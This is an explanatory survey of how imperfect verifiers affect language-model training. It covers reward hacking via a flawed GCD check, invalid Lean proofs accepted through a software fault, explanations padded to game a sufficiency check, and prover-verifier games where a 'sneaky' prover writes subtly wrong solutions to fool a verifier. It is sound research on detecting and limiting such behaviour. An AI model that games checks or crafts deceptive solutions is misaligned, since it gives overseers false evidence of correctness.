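Unit tests compare a program's results with the expected ones on chosen inputs, so they can show that the program is wrong but not that it is right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this limitation affects training. Their models had to label short Python functions "correct" or "buggy". A model was rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, even if the function was buggy, just as it would if unit tests missed the bug.

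The verdict "correct" isn't checked, so it always earns its reward on a buggy program, while "buggy" earns its reward only if the counterexample works. One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time before this training. For "buggy" to have the higher expected reward, a working counterexample must therefore earn more than 1/0.735, or 1.36, times as much as "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of threshold in seven conditions, including logic problems and school mathematics. Models trained above the threshold never ended up giving the unchecked verdict on most of the problems where it was wrong, while models trained well below it usually did. Rewarding counterexamples far too much caused the opposite mistake, and at three times the threshold, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

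People who check a model's work can also accept bad work or reject good work. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who makes many small checks and rejects the work at the first failure. Suppose a conference schedule breaks 100 of its 1,000 requirements. One randomly chosen check finds a broken requirement with probability 1/10, however persuasive the model is, and 44 checks bring the chance of missing them all below 1%. But a reviewer who wrongly sees a broken requirement in 2% of checks would reject a flawless schedule 59% of the time. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to do reliably.

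### Training finds the verifier's errors

A GCD verifier that doesn't test whether the answer divides both numbers would accept 252 as the GCD of 252 and 198, with the pair (1, 0), because 1 × 252 + 0 × 198 = 252. A model trained on honest transcripts may never write this, so the verifier could look perfect on a sample of the model's outputs. But reinforcement learning makes every accepted output more likely. If the model ever answers with the first number and the pair (1, 0), it has found a method that passes on every problem but is usually wrong. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, in which reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

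Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the reward can rise while the share of correct outputs falls. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The share of correct outputs then falls from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although the reward rises by 20 percentage points.

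With dots for rates of change over time, correctness changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more outputs, and the second is the loss from accepting a worse mixture. Reward hacking occurs when the loss exceeds the gain. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, a one-point rise in acceptance lowers correctness if $q$ rises by more than about 1.8 points. At $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$, the threshold is about 0.9 points.

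Moya and colleagues also derive when $q$ grows, for a model that follows the exact gradient of $p$ with a fixed verifier. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, wrongly accepted outputs and rejected outputs. Then $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with $q$, because wrongly accepted outputs contribute to each update in proportion to their share. The first term depends on the task. It is positive if favouring correct outputs over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. If it is negative enough, $q$ shrinks, so a verifier that makes some errors doesn't necessarily ruin training. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started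 at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

The training record alone cannot show that some accepted outputs are wrong, since the prompts, outputs and verdicts would look the same if every accepted output were right. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can tell the two cases apart. The result does not apply to a monitor that can do arithmetic or run extra tests, because such a monitor uses separate information about correctness.

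They tested one such source of information, *audits* that reveal whether an accepted output is really correct. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a wrong sequence that would pass this check because its last two digits were right. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then used audits to push the model away from wrongly accepted outputs, in a direction chosen not to change how fast acceptance grew. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The 2.2% result is an example of how far reward and correctness can diverge, but it isn't evidence of how often they do, because the researchers had planted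 the shortcut and fine-tuned the model on examples of it.

### Faults in formal proof checking

Even Lean's guarantee depends on the software that reports its verdict. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes wrote invalid proofs that passed the usual checks through a software fault. The model's developers had already reported this behaviour. Bodla and Yang therefore audited every accepted proof more strictly, by asking Lean which axioms the finished theorem depends on. On 659 problems from the Putnam competition, the audit changed the number solved considerably:

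| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search guided by Lean's verdicts | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search guided by Lean's verdicts | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was one. Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were invalid, so training the next model on them would have taught it many false proofs. The counts come from single runs, and Bodla and Yang do not claim that tree search causes the problem.

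The same audit found no invalid proofs of this kind from two other provers, or from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the other three benchmarks. The fault is therefore a reason to audit Lean proofs, but it doesn't justify distrusting them in general.

### Which errors do the most damage

Researchers can rarely measure how wrong a verifier is, because they have no perfect check to compare it with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has a perfect check. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

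A model with 4 billion parameters explained each decision by citing features. The exact score rewards it for citing the features that matter and leaving out the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the score compares the explanation with the rules and not with the model's own computation, so it is closer to validity. They trained the model against the exact check and against degraded versions of it, and recorded the exact score throughout. It started at 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs:

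| Verifier used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks whether any important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
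| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

Citing extra features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model trained against the sufficiency check learned to pad its explanations. One late example cites eight features when three determine the decision. In the first run, the score from this check was 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. The check for missing features has the same weakness.

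The decision-only check failed for a different reason. The model nearly always named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps every attempt got the same reward and the model learned nothing. The verifier that lacked a rule did little harm because this kind of training compares attempts with one another, and the verifier usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

A developer can therefore test a verifier's rankings before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known exact scores and measured how often it scored the worse one higher, counting each tie as half an error. The error rate was 50.4% for the decision-only check, which is about chance, and 20.8% for the sufficiency check. For the same amount of ranking error that reached the model, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that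 underrated them.

In repeat experiments with other software and models, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten runs, and in seven the harm was clearly more than chance would explain. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiments, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. The language-model judge was tested in only one run, so its good result is weak evidence that such judges are safe.

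### Training a judge of proofs

Ordinary mathematical proofs have no exact check, so developers train models to judge them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Training then went as follows:

1. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
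2. A verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and give a score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its own score and $s$ the expert's.
3. Experts also scored some of the verifier's analyses. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned to predict those scores.
4. The verifier continued training, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
5. A prover trained with the verifier's score as its reward.

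The meta-verifier closes a loophole in step 2, where a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the rise could reflect its own errors.

The prover also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

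where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures how accurate and well justified the self-assessment is. A prover that writes a worthless proof and explains accurately what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns nothing.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw held up, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks. But if every analysis misses a proof's flaws, the proof still receives a 1, and the next verifier is trained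 to accept them.

The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained verifier's scores. The system used a lot of computation. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

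### How reliable are trained judges?

Later projects have looked for cheaper labels and graders. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits, and reports that this cuts annotation work more than twelvefold. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small prover using grades from the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which graded about as well as the alternatives at much lower cost. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels an ordinary-language proof correct if a version in the formal language Lean compiles and a model confirms that the two match, so the label still depends partly on a model's judgement.

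Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how well leading models of mid-2026 judge proofs. They collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors in each. The last column of the table counts only rejections with a sound explanation, according to a model that compared each explanation with the experts' analysis:

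| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

If half of a prover's proofs are valid, these rates imply that about 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepts are wrong, as are 39% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts. Both figures are values of $q$ before training against the judge. The proofs are harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Newer models may do better.

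A model that writes proofs well may not judge them well. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on undergraduate problems but rejected the smallest share of invalid proofs among the 11 models tested.

Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, with a reward for sound explanations. Most of the annotated proofs contained errors, which could have taught the verifier to reject too many proofs, so they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on new proofs.

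### Training provers and verifiers together

If the verifier is fixed, a model can exploit the same error throughout training. In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier also trains, on the arguments that provers use against it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct.

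In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

Anil and colleagues prove that to guarantee a good rule, the verifier has to choose it before the prover chooses a strategy and before either sees the problem. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier sees the problem first, it can hard-code the right answer and ignore the prover. If both choose at once, a good rule is stable, but so is one that ignores every message.

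Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to school word problems with known answers. Both the prover and the verifier were models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. In each round, the verifier first learned to score solutions with right answers above those with wrong ones. One prover model was then trained in two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right answers in the *helpful* role and wrong answers in the *sneaky* role. The next round's verifier was trained on solutions from both roles.

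The deceptive solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early deceptive solution contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake.

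The verifiers also became harder to fool. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Training with a very small verifier was unstable. These results cover particular attacks and do not establish soundness against every possible prover.

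### The cost of being easy to check

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did on less optimised ones. After training with the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from before training, but the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. The answer key contained only final answers, so the helpful prover could still earn a reward for a solution with a false but convincing step.

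In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) suggest avoiding the tax by separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the proof that supports it. They train a *solver* only to get right answers, and a *translator* then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. On school word problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game. The translator is meant to keep the solver's answer, and did so in 99.8% of cases.

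The comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee's ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge could explain much of its low accuracy. The experiments used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total, so a user depends on the verifier to reject those arguments. Even a valid translation is not a faithful trace, because another model wrote it after the solver had found the answer.
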